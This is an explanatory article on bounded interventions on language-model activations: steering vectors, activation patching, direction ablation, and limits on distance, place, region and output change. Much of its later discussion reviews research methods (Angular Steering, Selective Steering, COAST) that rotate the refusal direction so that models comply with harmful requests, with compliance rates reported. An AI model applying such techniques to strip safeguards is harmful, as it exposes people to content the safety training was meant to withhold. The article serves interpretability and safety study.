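# Bounded interventions on neural network activations: how they work, how their influence is measured, and what they guarantee

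## Changing a model's activations, and what can be bounded

A language model computes its output in stages, and each stage produces long lists of numbers called activations. An intervention changes some of these numbers while the model runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The CS 221M lecture slides *interventions* group these changes by purpose: removing information from the model, finding which part of it causes a behaviour, and controlling what it writes.

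An intervention is bounded if it keeps to a stated limit. The term is not standard, and researchers also speak of budgets, constraints and certificates. These limits can apply to different quantities, and much confusion comes from treating a limit on one quantity as a guarantee about another. Telling the quantities apart requires a rough understanding of how a neural network works.

### From text to a next-token distribution

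Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's layers in a way that most later work has adopted. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens' vectors, and an MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes something from the vectors and adds the result to the token's vector rather than overwriting it. A token's running vector, called the residual stream, is therefore always the sum of its starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

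After the last layer the model turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome", and the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model assigns "Paris" a logit of 2.2 and "Rome" a logit of 0, their probabilities are about 0.9 and 0.1. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

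The residual stream is easy to edit because an outsider can add a vector to it just as a layer does. Because layers add to the stream, an edit also carries forward to later layers. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, and attention can carry it to later tokens.

### Three ways to edit an activation

Write $h$ for the activation at one layer and one token, and $h'$ for the same activation after the edit.

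**Adding a steering vector.** The formula is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The usual recipe for $v$ is to run the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that show its opposite, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If the two averages are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, their difference is $v = (2, 0)$. Steering the activation $(0, 4)$ with strength 0.5 adds $0.5v = (1, 0)$, which gives $(1, 4)$.

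Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used this recipe with multiple-choice questions. One question was whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They ran each question twice, ending once with the letter for "yes" and once with the letter for "no", and recorded the activation at that letter. The vector is the difference between the two activations, averaged over all the questions. What the two versions share, such as topic and format, cancels out. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction or change) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it instead lowered the probability to 0.45.

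**Patching from another run.** Here the new activation comes from the same place in a run on a different text:

$$h'_{\text{run B}} = h_{\text{run A}}$$

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the following procedure. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one. The experimenter measures how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change, and repeats this for other layers and positions. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the patched activation carried enough information about the landmark to cause the shift. The choice of texts determines what the experiment can find. For example, patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model stores the language, but may not show how it handles the landmark.

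Patching has no strength setting. It is equivalent to the addition $h_B + (h_A - h_B)$, so the size of the change is the distance between the two runs' activations.

**Ablating a direction.** This edit removes the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If $r$ is a vector of length 1 and $h \cdot r$ is the dot product (multiply matching entries and sum), then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

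Cruder forms of ablation set a whole component to zero or to its average over a dataset. Zero can itself distort the output. For example, CS 221M describes a six-neuron network that returns the larger of two numbers. Given 3 and 5, it normally returns 5, but it returns 8 if one particular neuron is set to zero, because the 3 then also reaches the last step, which adds it to the 5. Removing a single direction changes less of the activation but has a similar weakness. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that the resulting activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and reports that one model produced nonsense under this edit.

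### Measuring the edit and its effect

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so $(3, 4)$ has length 5. A steering edit moves the activation by $|\alpha|$ times the length of $v$. The strength $\alpha$ alone therefore doesn't determine how far the activation moves, since strength 2 with a vector of length 5 moves it as far as strength 10 with a vector of length 1.

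Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a steering vector with 320 random directions in the model Qwen3-14B, and the cosines had a standard deviation of only 0.014.

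Neither measure concerns the output. The Jacobian makes that connection. It is a table with a row for each output number and a column for each number in the activation, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes when that one number changes slightly. If $F$ stands for the rest of the network, from the edited activation to the logits, and $J$ for its Jacobian at $h$, then for small edits

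$$F(h + \alpha v) \approx F(h) + \alpha J v$$

Two edits of length 1 can have very different effects. Suppose the activation in the two-token model has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 shrinks the gap between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits by 1.8, from 2.2 to 0.4, which changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.6 and 0.4. Raising the second by 1 shrinks the gap by only 0.02, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

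The response is exactly linear in this toy example, but a real network's Jacobian changes as the activation moves, so the linear approximation holds only near the original activation. *RealControlBench* (2026) warns that bounds derived this way can become vacuous (true but useless) once an edit moves the activation far from the region where the bounds were calibrated.

KL divergence measures how far the edited distribution $Q$ lies from the original distribution $P$:

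$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

For the larger of the two toy edits this is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 \approx 0.23$$

For the smaller one, the divergence is about 0.00002. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. It also depends on the order of the distributions, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the example gives a different value, 0.31.

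### The linear assumption

All three edits are arithmetic and can be done with any vector. Labeling a vector "honesty" or "refusal" requires a further assumption. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If this is true of honesty, moving activations along the honesty direction changes honesty.

The linear representation hypothesis, that models represent features as directions, is an assumption that often goes unexamined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of papers that rely on it to justify their methods. The survey separates a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is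 hard to refute but uninformative, because finding a direction for sentiment in one model does not show that the model has one for honesty, or that another model has one for sentiment. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Weights to Activations* that steering needs only approximate linearity where one intervenes. That seems fair, but it means researchers have to check the assumption for each concept, layer and model.

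### Where the methods came from, and why people wanted limits

Editing a model's internal values is older than large language models. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to image generators, where researchers changed facial expressions by moving an internal vector along a line, and to a 2017 language model, where holding a single "sentiment neuron" at a fixed value controlled the tone of the text.

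*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies a method from statistics that separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly but also give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them also affects the outcome. In a language model, the intermediate variables are neurons and attention heads. In one example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, Vig and colleagues kept the sentence about the nurse and set only that neuron to its value in the sentence about the man. They called the resulting change the indirect effect. This is activation patching applied to a single neuron.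 They found that much of the gender effect passes through relatively few components.

Steering in its present form dates from 2023. Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, a slow optimisation method. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the scaled difference to the model's activations on other prompts. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" instead of an insult. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

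The same experiments showed why a limit is desirable. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT to continue negative film reviews positively, the success rate rose from 0.445 to 0.564, but their measure of disfluency more than doubled, from 9.38 to 20.95. Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range of multipliers because large ones lowered the quality of open-ended answers, as rated by GPT-4 and human readers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes the same trade-off, in which steering too weakly fails to produce the behaviour and steering too strongly degrades performance beyond repair.

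Luo and colleagues instead wanted to compare vectors at similar doses. A steered model may behave differently because the vector carries the intended concept or because it disrupts the model in general. Comparing the vector with others can help separate these explanations, but only if the doses are comparable.

Prompting and steering both act at inference time, and prompting is often more effective, as *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found overall. But steering strength can be adjusted continuously, unlike a prompt, which is made of discrete words. Steering is also easier to undo than fine-tuning, which alters the weights, because one can just stop adding the vector. It takes little compute as well; Panickssery and colleagues built a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor. Their vector also worked on top of a prompt. An instruction to be corrigible raised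 the 0.57 reported above to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. The main practical obstacle is that the user needs access to the model's activations, which commercial interfaces generally did not allow when Turner and colleagues wrote.

### Four kinds of limit

A bounded intervention respects at least one of these limits, stated in advance.

1. **Distance: how far the activation moves.** The condition is $\|h' - h\| \le \varepsilon$, where the double bars denote length. For steering, this caps $|\alpha|$ times the length of $v$. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, limits a related quantity, the "intervention energy", which is the squared length of the change, summed over all edited places and averaged over prompts.
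2. **Place and time: where and when the intervention acts.** The edit may touch only certain layers, components or tokens, or only certain moments. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at one layer, and only to tokens after the user's prompt.
3. **Region: which activations may result.** The condition is that $h'$ lies in a chosen set, for instance near the activations that the model produces on real text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point to work by Cheng and others from 2024 that derives guarantees for driving activations into a prescribed region.
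4. **Output: how much the model's predictions may change.** The condition is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') \le \delta$, where $P$ and $P'$ are the predictions before and after the edit. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) scales its steering vectors under such a constraint. Luo and colleagues tuned the strength of every vector until the average divergence on a set of neutral prompts fell between 0.09 and 0.11.

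A limit of one kind does not imply a limit of another. The toy model has already shown this for distance and output: two edits of equal length produced divergences more than ten thousand times apart. Luo and colleagues give the general reason. For small strengths the divergence is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^{\top} F v$$

where $F$ is now the Fisher information, a matrix that records how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. Fixing the length of $v$ leaves $v^{\top} F v$ free. The implication fails in reverse as well. An edit of length 10 along the toy model's insensitive number goes ten times as far as the edit that nearly overturned the answer, and causes less than a hundredth of its divergence.

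A limit on place restricts where the change enters the network, but not how large the change is or where its effects end up. The effects spread because the residual stream carries the change through every later layer.

A region limit can allow a large change to an activation, because the activation can cross a large region without leaving it. The limit can also rule out a tiny change if the activation starts near the edge. Staying among natural activations doesn't keep the output the same either. The activation that Heimersheim and Nanda copy from the Louvre sentence is natural, since the model produced it on real text, and they copy it to move the answer from Rome towards Paris.

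Deriving one limit from another requires an extra fact about the network. For example, if the logits never change by more than some constant times the distance the activation moves, then a limit on that distance also limits the change in the logits. The Jacobian gives such a constant only approximately, and only near the activation where it was computed.

In Zhang's framework, an intervention receives a "control certificate" if it meets three separate conditions: it must come close enough to the target behaviour, change predictions on unrelated prompts by no more than a set amount, and stay within the energy limit. A separate limit applies to the number of places it may edit. Zhang uses the Jacobian to propose an edit, then tests the conditions in the full model. The certificate covers only the finite sets of prompts tested.

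## Limiting how far an activation moves

A distance limit can cap the length of the vector that an intervention adds, that length relative to the activation's length, or the angle through which the activation turns. A small example shows how these caps differ. Let the activation be $h = (3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5, and let the steering direction be $d = (0, 0, 1)$, which has length 1. The third coordinate represents the concept to be steered, and the first two represent everything else the activation encodes. The cosine between $h$ and $d$ is 0.

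### Fixed and scaled strengths

With a fixed strength of 2, every activation moves by 2. The example becomes $(3, 4, 2)$, which has length 5.39 and cosine 0.37 with $d$. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed strength, calibrated once with every token steered and kept for the other experiments. It also found that the best strength rises when fewer tokens are steered, so a cap that suits one schedule may be too tight or too loose for another.

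Moving two activations by the same distance can change their directions by different amounts. Suppose another token's activation is $(6, 8, 0)$, which points the same way as $h$ but is twice as long. Adding $2d$ to it gives a cosine with $d$ of only 0.20. This difference matters because many current models discard an activation's length before each computation. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) notes that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 apply RMSNorm before every attention part and every MLP. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. It gives the same output for $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(6, 8, 0)$, but different outputs once $2d$ has been added to each.

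Activation lengths also differ greatly between layers, since each layer adds to the residual stream. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that lengths in Qwen2.5-7B grow rapidly in the early layers, stay stable in the middle and rise steeply near the output. A strength tuned at one layer can therefore be far too weak or too strong at another.

A simple remedy is to set $\alpha = cL$, where $L$ is the typical activation length at the layer. With $c = 0.4$, a layer where $L = 5$ gets a strength of 2, and a layer where $L = 50$ gets 20. No activation then moves by more than 40% of the typical length at its layer.

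This works well only if most activations at a layer have lengths near the average. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the spread of lengths in seven models. In the Llama and Qwen models, lengths were fairly concentrated in the middle and later layers, except that the first token of a prompt had its own distribution of lengths. In Gemma, lengths varied much more at most layers. Aparin and Gaintseva tentatively attribute this to the extra normalisation in Gemma's architecture.

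One can instead use each activation's own length. The activation $(6, 8, 0)$ then receives $4d$ and ends at the same cosine as $h$, 0.37. But tokens whose activations already lean towards $d$ still end up with a higher cosine than the rest. To bring every token to the same cosine $\gamma$, one has to solve for its strength:

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma\, p}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - h \cdot d$$

Here $p$ is the length of the part of $h$ perpendicular to $d$. In the example, $p = 5$ and $h \cdot d = 0$, so targets of 0.37, 0.7 and 0.99 require strengths of 2, 4.9 and about 35, respectively. Fixing the final angle therefore removes the cap on how far the activation moves.

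### Keeping the original length

Adding the vector lengthened the example activation from 5 to 5.39. Later layers may work poorly on activations of unusual length, so several methods restore the original length. The simplest method rescales the activation after adding the vector. In the example, multiplying $(3, 4, 2)$ by $5/5.39$ gives about $(2.79, 3.71, 1.86)$.

Rotation reaches the same point directly. Let $u$ be the vector of length 1 along the part of $h$ perpendicular to $d$, here $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The activation with the original length and cosine $\gamma$ is

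$$x = \|h\| \left(\gamma\, d + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; u\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.37$ this again gives $(2.79, 3.71, 1.86)$. The move is called spherical interpolation, or Slerp, because it follows the shortest path along a sphere from $h$ towards $d$. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) traces length-preserving steering back to a 2024 method called Householder pseudo-rotation. In practice, Slerp lets the user set the final cosine, whereas rescaled addition with a fixed $\alpha$ gives a cosine that varies from token to token.

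A rotation method also needs a limit on the angle, because an activation can keep its length and still move far from where it started. Turning a vector $h$ through an angle $\psi$ moves it by a distance of $2\|h\|\sin(\psi/2)$. In the example, the turn of 21.8 degrees moves the activation by 1.89. A turn of 90 degrees would produce $(0, 0, 5)$, which still has length 5 but has zeros in the first two coordinates.

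Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether preserving an activation's length is worthwhile when steering. They steered seven models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. First they trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from activations. Classifiers given activations rescaled to length 1 did about as well as those given the originals, and classifiers given only the length did little better than chance, so the information about these concepts lies in the activation's direction.

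They then compared Slerp with addition at the same final cosine for each token, so that only the length differed. At high cosines, Slerp had much worse fluency than addition and much lower accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. At a cosine of 0.7, making the rotated activation 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the steered behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

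The example suggests why. At a cosine of 0.7, rotation gives $(2.14, 2.86, 3.5)$, and addition gives $(3, 4, 4.9)$, with length 7. Both point the same way, so the next RMSNorm makes them identical. But the residual stream carries the unnormalised vector forward, and rotation has shrunk its first two coordinates by 29%, so whatever later layers add will be larger relative to those coordinates. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly hypothesise that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less room for other information. They tried only four length factors and give no rule for choosing one.

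Restoring the activation's length made little difference in the other case tested, where the intervention had the same strength at every token. These experiments therefore only weakly support the usual argument for preserving length, which is that it protects fluency. At strong settings, they suggest that it reduces fluency.

### Rotating in a fixed plane

Slerp turns each activation in the plane that contains $h$ and $d$, so the plane changes with every token. Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering uses one fixed plane instead. They compute a candidate refusal direction at two points in every layer, as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The candidate most similar to the others becomes the first axis, $b_1$. The second axis, $b_2$, comes from the direction in which the candidates vary most, after removal of its overlap with $b_1$. If $h_P$ is the part of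 $h$ that lies in the plane, the edit is

$$x = h - h_P + \|h_P\| \left(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2\right)$$

The part of the activation outside the plane does not change. In the example, let $b_1 = d$ and $b_2 = (1, 0, 0)$. The part of $h$ in the plane is then $(3, 0, 0)$. Setting $\theta$ to 51.8 degrees gives about $(2.36, 4, 1.86)$, which again has length 5 and a cosine of 0.37 with $d$. The second coordinate stays at 4, while the first falls from 3 to 2.36. No angle can raise the cosine above 0.6, because the part of $h$ in the plane has length 3 and $h$ has length 5.

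Vu and Nguyen apply the edit just after each normalisation, to the copy that attention or the MLP reads, and leave the residual stream unchanged. They tested it on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, moving $\theta$ around the circle in ten-degree steps. As $\theta$ changed, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

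The basic version often made the two smallest models incoherent, and Qwen2.5-3B sometimes refused English prompts in Chinese. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already have a positive component along $b_1$, kept perplexity closer to normal. It also mostly preserved benchmark accuracy, though Qwen2.5-3B lost accuracy across about a third of the circle.

Dang and Ngo attribute such breakdowns to a change in the activation's length, but Angular Steering's formula preserves length. It leaves $h - h_P$ unchanged and replaces $h_P$ with a vector of equal length in the same plane. The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the total length stays the same. Dang and Ngo claim to prove otherwise, but they show only that setting $\theta = 0$ can change the activation, and they wrongly infer that its length must change too.

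The paper's own method, Selective Steering, does differ from Angular Steering, but for another reason. Angular Steering rotates every activation *to* a given angle, whereas Selective Steering rotates every activation *by* a given angle. For example, rotating $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(-3, 4, 0)$ to 51.8 degrees sends both to $(2.36, 4, 1.86)$. Rotating both by 38.2 degrees sends the first to that same point but the second to $(-2.36, 4, -1.86)$. This keeps the two activations distinct but moves the second away from $d$.

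Erasing such differences may matter more for some behaviours than for others. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Angular Steering improved results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by only 2.2 percentage points on average. It attributes this small gain to the method moving all activations to the same angle, which may be enough for a yes-or-no behaviour like refusal.

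Selective Steering also skips layers where the average activations for harmful and harmless requests fall on the same side of zero along the refusal direction. In Dang and Ngo's tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Selective Steering made the model comply with 74% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for basic Angular Steering and 39% for the adaptive version. On Llama-3.1-8B, Selective Steering and the adaptive version tied at 78%.

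It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the kind of rotation. When Dang and Ngo applied their rotation at all layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate fell to 31%, so the choice of layers matters a lot. They also ran both formulas at the same selected layers and found 74% for theirs and 3% for Angular Steering's. But they used the number of degrees that worked best for their own formula in both cases, and rotating to 200 degrees is a different edit from rotating by 200 degrees. The baseline scores are another reason for doubt, because plain addition and basic Angular Steering have identical compliance scores, to four decimal places, on all eight models.

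### COAST: making the move cost less

The rotations so far reach the same length and cosine but change the other coordinates differently. Slerp shrinks the first two in proportion, while the fixed-plane rotation shrinks only the first. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces COAST, a method for finding the endpoint that disturbs other features least.

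Suppose the model represents some other feature as a direction $f$. Moving from $h$ to $x$ changes the activation's component along $f$ by $f \cdot (x-h)$. Squaring this change and averaging over all the other features gives what Nguyen and colleagues call collateral damage:

$$J(x) = (x-h)^{\top}\, \Sigma\, (x-h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[f f^{\top}\right]$$

COAST looks for the $x$ with the lowest $J$ among all activations that have the original length and the chosen cosine with $d$.

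Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so researchers have to obtain $\Sigma$ another way. One option is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into many candidate features, but each layer of interest needs its own. Nguyen and colleagues instead use the second-moment matrix of ordinary activations, $\mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}]$. They estimate it at each edited point from 100,000 tokens of web text, with each activation scaled to length 1. With this matrix, a change of a given size counts for more along directions where ordinary activations tend to be large.

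In the example, let $\Sigma$ be a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 1 and 1. Moving one unit along the first coordinate then costs 10, and moving one unit along the second costs 1. Slerp lowers the first coordinate by 0.215 and the second by 0.286, so together they cost

$$10 \times 0.215^2 + 0.286^2 \approx 0.54$$

The cheapest endpoint is about $(2.96, 3.57, 1.86)$. It almost spares the first coordinate and takes more from the second, for a cost of

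$$10 \times 0.035^2 + 0.428^2 \approx 0.20$$

The third coordinate adds another 3.45 to the weighted squared distance in both cases because the target cosine fixes its value, so COAST can reduce only the contribution from the other two. COAST's endpoint is slightly further from $h$ than Slerp's in ordinary distance, 1.91 against 1.89. The fixed-plane endpoint $(2.36, 4, 1.86)$ lowers only the first coordinate, the most heavily weighted one, and its weighted squared distance would be 4.15 before the third coordinate is counted.

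If COAST penalizes movement equally in all directions, it picks the nearest endpoint and reduces to Slerp. Nguyen and colleagues show that Slerp is also the best choice for limiting the worst possible change to any other feature when all one knows about those features is that they are perpendicular to $d$. COAST can improve on Slerp only to the extent that $\Sigma$ contains real information about which directions to penalize more.

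To find the endpoint, COAST begins at the Slerp solution and moves in the direction that lowers $J$ fastest, along a curve on which length and cosine stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues state a theorem that this descent, followed continuously, always ends at the lowest possible cost. That is true for the diagonal matrix above, but it fails for some matrices that link $d$ to other directions. Scale the example to length 1, keep the same target cosine, and use

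$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 3 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The descent stops at a local minimum, where the objective value is 1.09. The global minimum is 0.28, at about $(0.63, -0.68, 0.37)$. A matrix estimated from real activations need not keep $d$ separate from the other directions, so the condition matters in practice. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a slower method that can guarantee the best solution because it finds every candidate solution of an equation in one unknown.

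The example also shows that an optimal edit can be strange. The optimal endpoint reverses the sign of the second coordinate, from 0.8 to −0.68. Under this $\Sigma$ the second and third coordinates tend to rise together, so lowering one offsets the penalty for raising the other. The penalty does not measure whether a model would behave normally after such a reversal.

### What COAST achieved in experiments

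Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B. They counted steering as successful when the model complied with a harmful request it was meant to refuse, as judged by HarmBench, a standard test for such failures. A high score therefore means that steering strongly controlled refusal by disabling a safeguard. They measured side effects with tinyBenchmarks, 100-question versions of six common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

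COAST's accuracy was up to 20% better than plain addition's at the same success rate, and its success rate was up to 30% better than Angular Steering's. On Gemma-2-9B, reaching a success rate of 30 to 40% with addition reduced performance by 10 to 20%, while Angular Steering preserved performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Angular Steering's low success rate to rotating within a fixed plane, which cannot always produce the desired cosine.

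The comparison that isolates $\Sigma$ is the one with Slerp, since both methods keep the length and aim for the same cosine. The averages over all steering settings are nearly equal:

| Model | Success: Slerp | Success: COAST | Accuracy: Slerp | Accuracy: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |
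| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |

COAST's largest gain in success over Slerp is about two points, and their accuracy never differs by more than 0.33 points. Most of COAST's advantage over addition and Angular Steering must therefore come from what it shares with Slerp.

One of these is an adaptive target. Nguyen and colleagues set the target by multiplying the user's setting, a number between −1 and 1, by the size of the activation's current cosine with $d$. Steering can then shrink or reverse the activation's alignment with $d$ but never increase its size. The running example, with a cosine of 0, would not move. This is a strong limit by itself, and it means that activations at tokens that have little to do with refusal change little. Addition and Angular Steering ran without it. Angular Steering also used one direction throughout the model, while the other methods used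 a separate direction at each edited point.

To save time, COAST also took only one descent step in these experiments. In the diagonal example, one step with the same settings lowers the objective for the first two coordinates from 0.54 to 0.32, while the optimum is 0.20. More steps might widen the gap between COAST and Slerp. With one step, generation was about 1 to 4% slower than without steering.

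The main evidence that $J$ tracks real damage comes from Qwen2.5-14B. Nguyen and colleagues steered it at many strengths, by addition and by COAST, and compared the average collateral damage with accuracy. The correlation was stronger than −0.9 on each of the six benchmarks. But stronger steering raises $J$ and usually lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of an edit's size would correlate with accuracy in such a test. Showing that $\Sigma$ adds something would require comparing $J$ with plain distance as a predictor of accuracy, or comparing edits of equal distance but different $J$.

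Weighting directions the opposite way is also defensible. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a data point is, uses the *inverse* of the covariance matrix, a close relative of $\Sigma$. It penalizes movement less along directions where ordinary activations vary a lot, since the result still looks ordinary. With the inverse of the diagonal matrix above, the best endpoint in the example would be about $(2.49, 3.92, 1.86)$, which reduces mainly the first coordinate, whereas COAST reduces mainly the second. COAST's weighting protects the directions the model uses most, while the inverse weighting keeps the activation typical. Geometry alone doesn't determine which better protects behaviour.

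Neither measure accounts for how later layers process the change. Luo and colleagues' approximation of the KL divergence has the same form as $J$, but it weights directions by the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to them. COAST weights directions by how large ordinary activations are along them, which can differ from how much those directions affect the next token. It can therefore heavily penalize a change that barely affects the prediction and lightly penalize one that affects it a great deal.

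## Limiting where and when the intervention acts

A distance limit applies to one activation at a time. A transformer produces an activation for every token at every layer, so an edit can respect the limit at each of them and still add up to a large change. Many researchers therefore also restrict where and when they edit. Most of their methods have the form

$$h' = h + g\,v$$

where the strength $g$ is zero at most places or moments. Some methods search for the best places in advance, and others compute $g$ from the activation while the model runs.

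### Searching for a few sites

Zhang treats choosing where to intervene as a search problem. Each candidate consists of a site (a layer, a component such as an attention head, and a token position) and a direction, which is the vector to add there. Candidates can come from any method that finds influential sites, including activation patching. An intervention gives every candidate a strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. In the main experiments, at most eight could be nonzero.

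Zhang's framework also limits the intervention energy, which is calculated from the squared lengths of the added vectors. On a single prompt, adding a vector of length 3 at one head and a vector of length 4 at another gives an energy of 9 + 16 = 25.

Zhang expresses the behaviour as a readout, which is one or more numbers computed from the model's output, such as the gap between two logits. Let $q$ list the changes in the readout that the experimenter wants on each prompt, and let $a$ list the changes that the intervention achieves. With tolerances $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $\kappa$, and without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the three conditions for a control certificate are

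$$\frac{\|q-a\|}{\|q\|}\le\varepsilon,\qquad L_{\text{off}}\le\delta,\qquad E\le\kappa$$

$E$ is the energy. $L_{\text{off}}$ is the average change in the output on a separate set of prompts, typically measured as the KL divergence from the unedited to the edited predictions. Without an intervention, the target error is 1, and in Zhang's experiments, 0.4 or less counts as success.

Trying every combination to find such an intervention is impractical, because even GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, gives about 3.8 trillion ways to choose eight. Zhang instead starts from a linear prediction. Multiplying the readout's Jacobian by a candidate's direction gives the rate at which the readout changes as that candidate's strength rises from zero. The predicted effect of several candidates together is the sum of their separate effects.

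Two algorithms use these predictions to pick candidates one by one. Suppose the logit gap should rise by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on two others. Candidate A raises it by 4 on the first prompt only, and candidate B raises it by 1 on each of the other two. Driver-OMP favours the candidate that best accounts for the remaining squared error, so it starts with A, which reduces that error from 18 to 2. Coverage-Driver adds up the share of the requested rise achieved on each prompt, so it starts with B, which achieves the full rise on two prompts. The target error would be 0.33 with A alone and 0.94 with B alone.

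The candidates' effects overlap, so the next step refits all the chosen strengths together. The refit minimises the predicted target error plus penalties for energy and predicted off-target change, while staying within the energy limit. The final step, running the edited model and measuring the three quantities, is the only one that can justify the certificate.

Coverage-Driver comes with a guarantee of its own. Picking greedily achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best coverage possible with the same number of candidates, provided that nothing except that number restricts the choice. But coverage is itself a linear prediction, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the real model. A second theorem bounds the gap between the predicted changes $a_{\text{lin}}$ and the real ones:

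$$\|a - a_{\text{lin}}\| \le \tfrac{L}{2}\,E$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the Jacobian changes as the strengths vary within the energy limit. Halving every strength cuts both the energy and the bound to a quarter. The energy limit therefore also keeps the edit small enough for the linear prediction to be reliable, but only if $L$ is small.

Adding up separate effects may not always predict what an intervention does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steer for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated one. Adding up separate effects would miss both results. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they may be rare in practice, but they are a strong reason to check the effects in the full model.

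### What Zhang's six tests found

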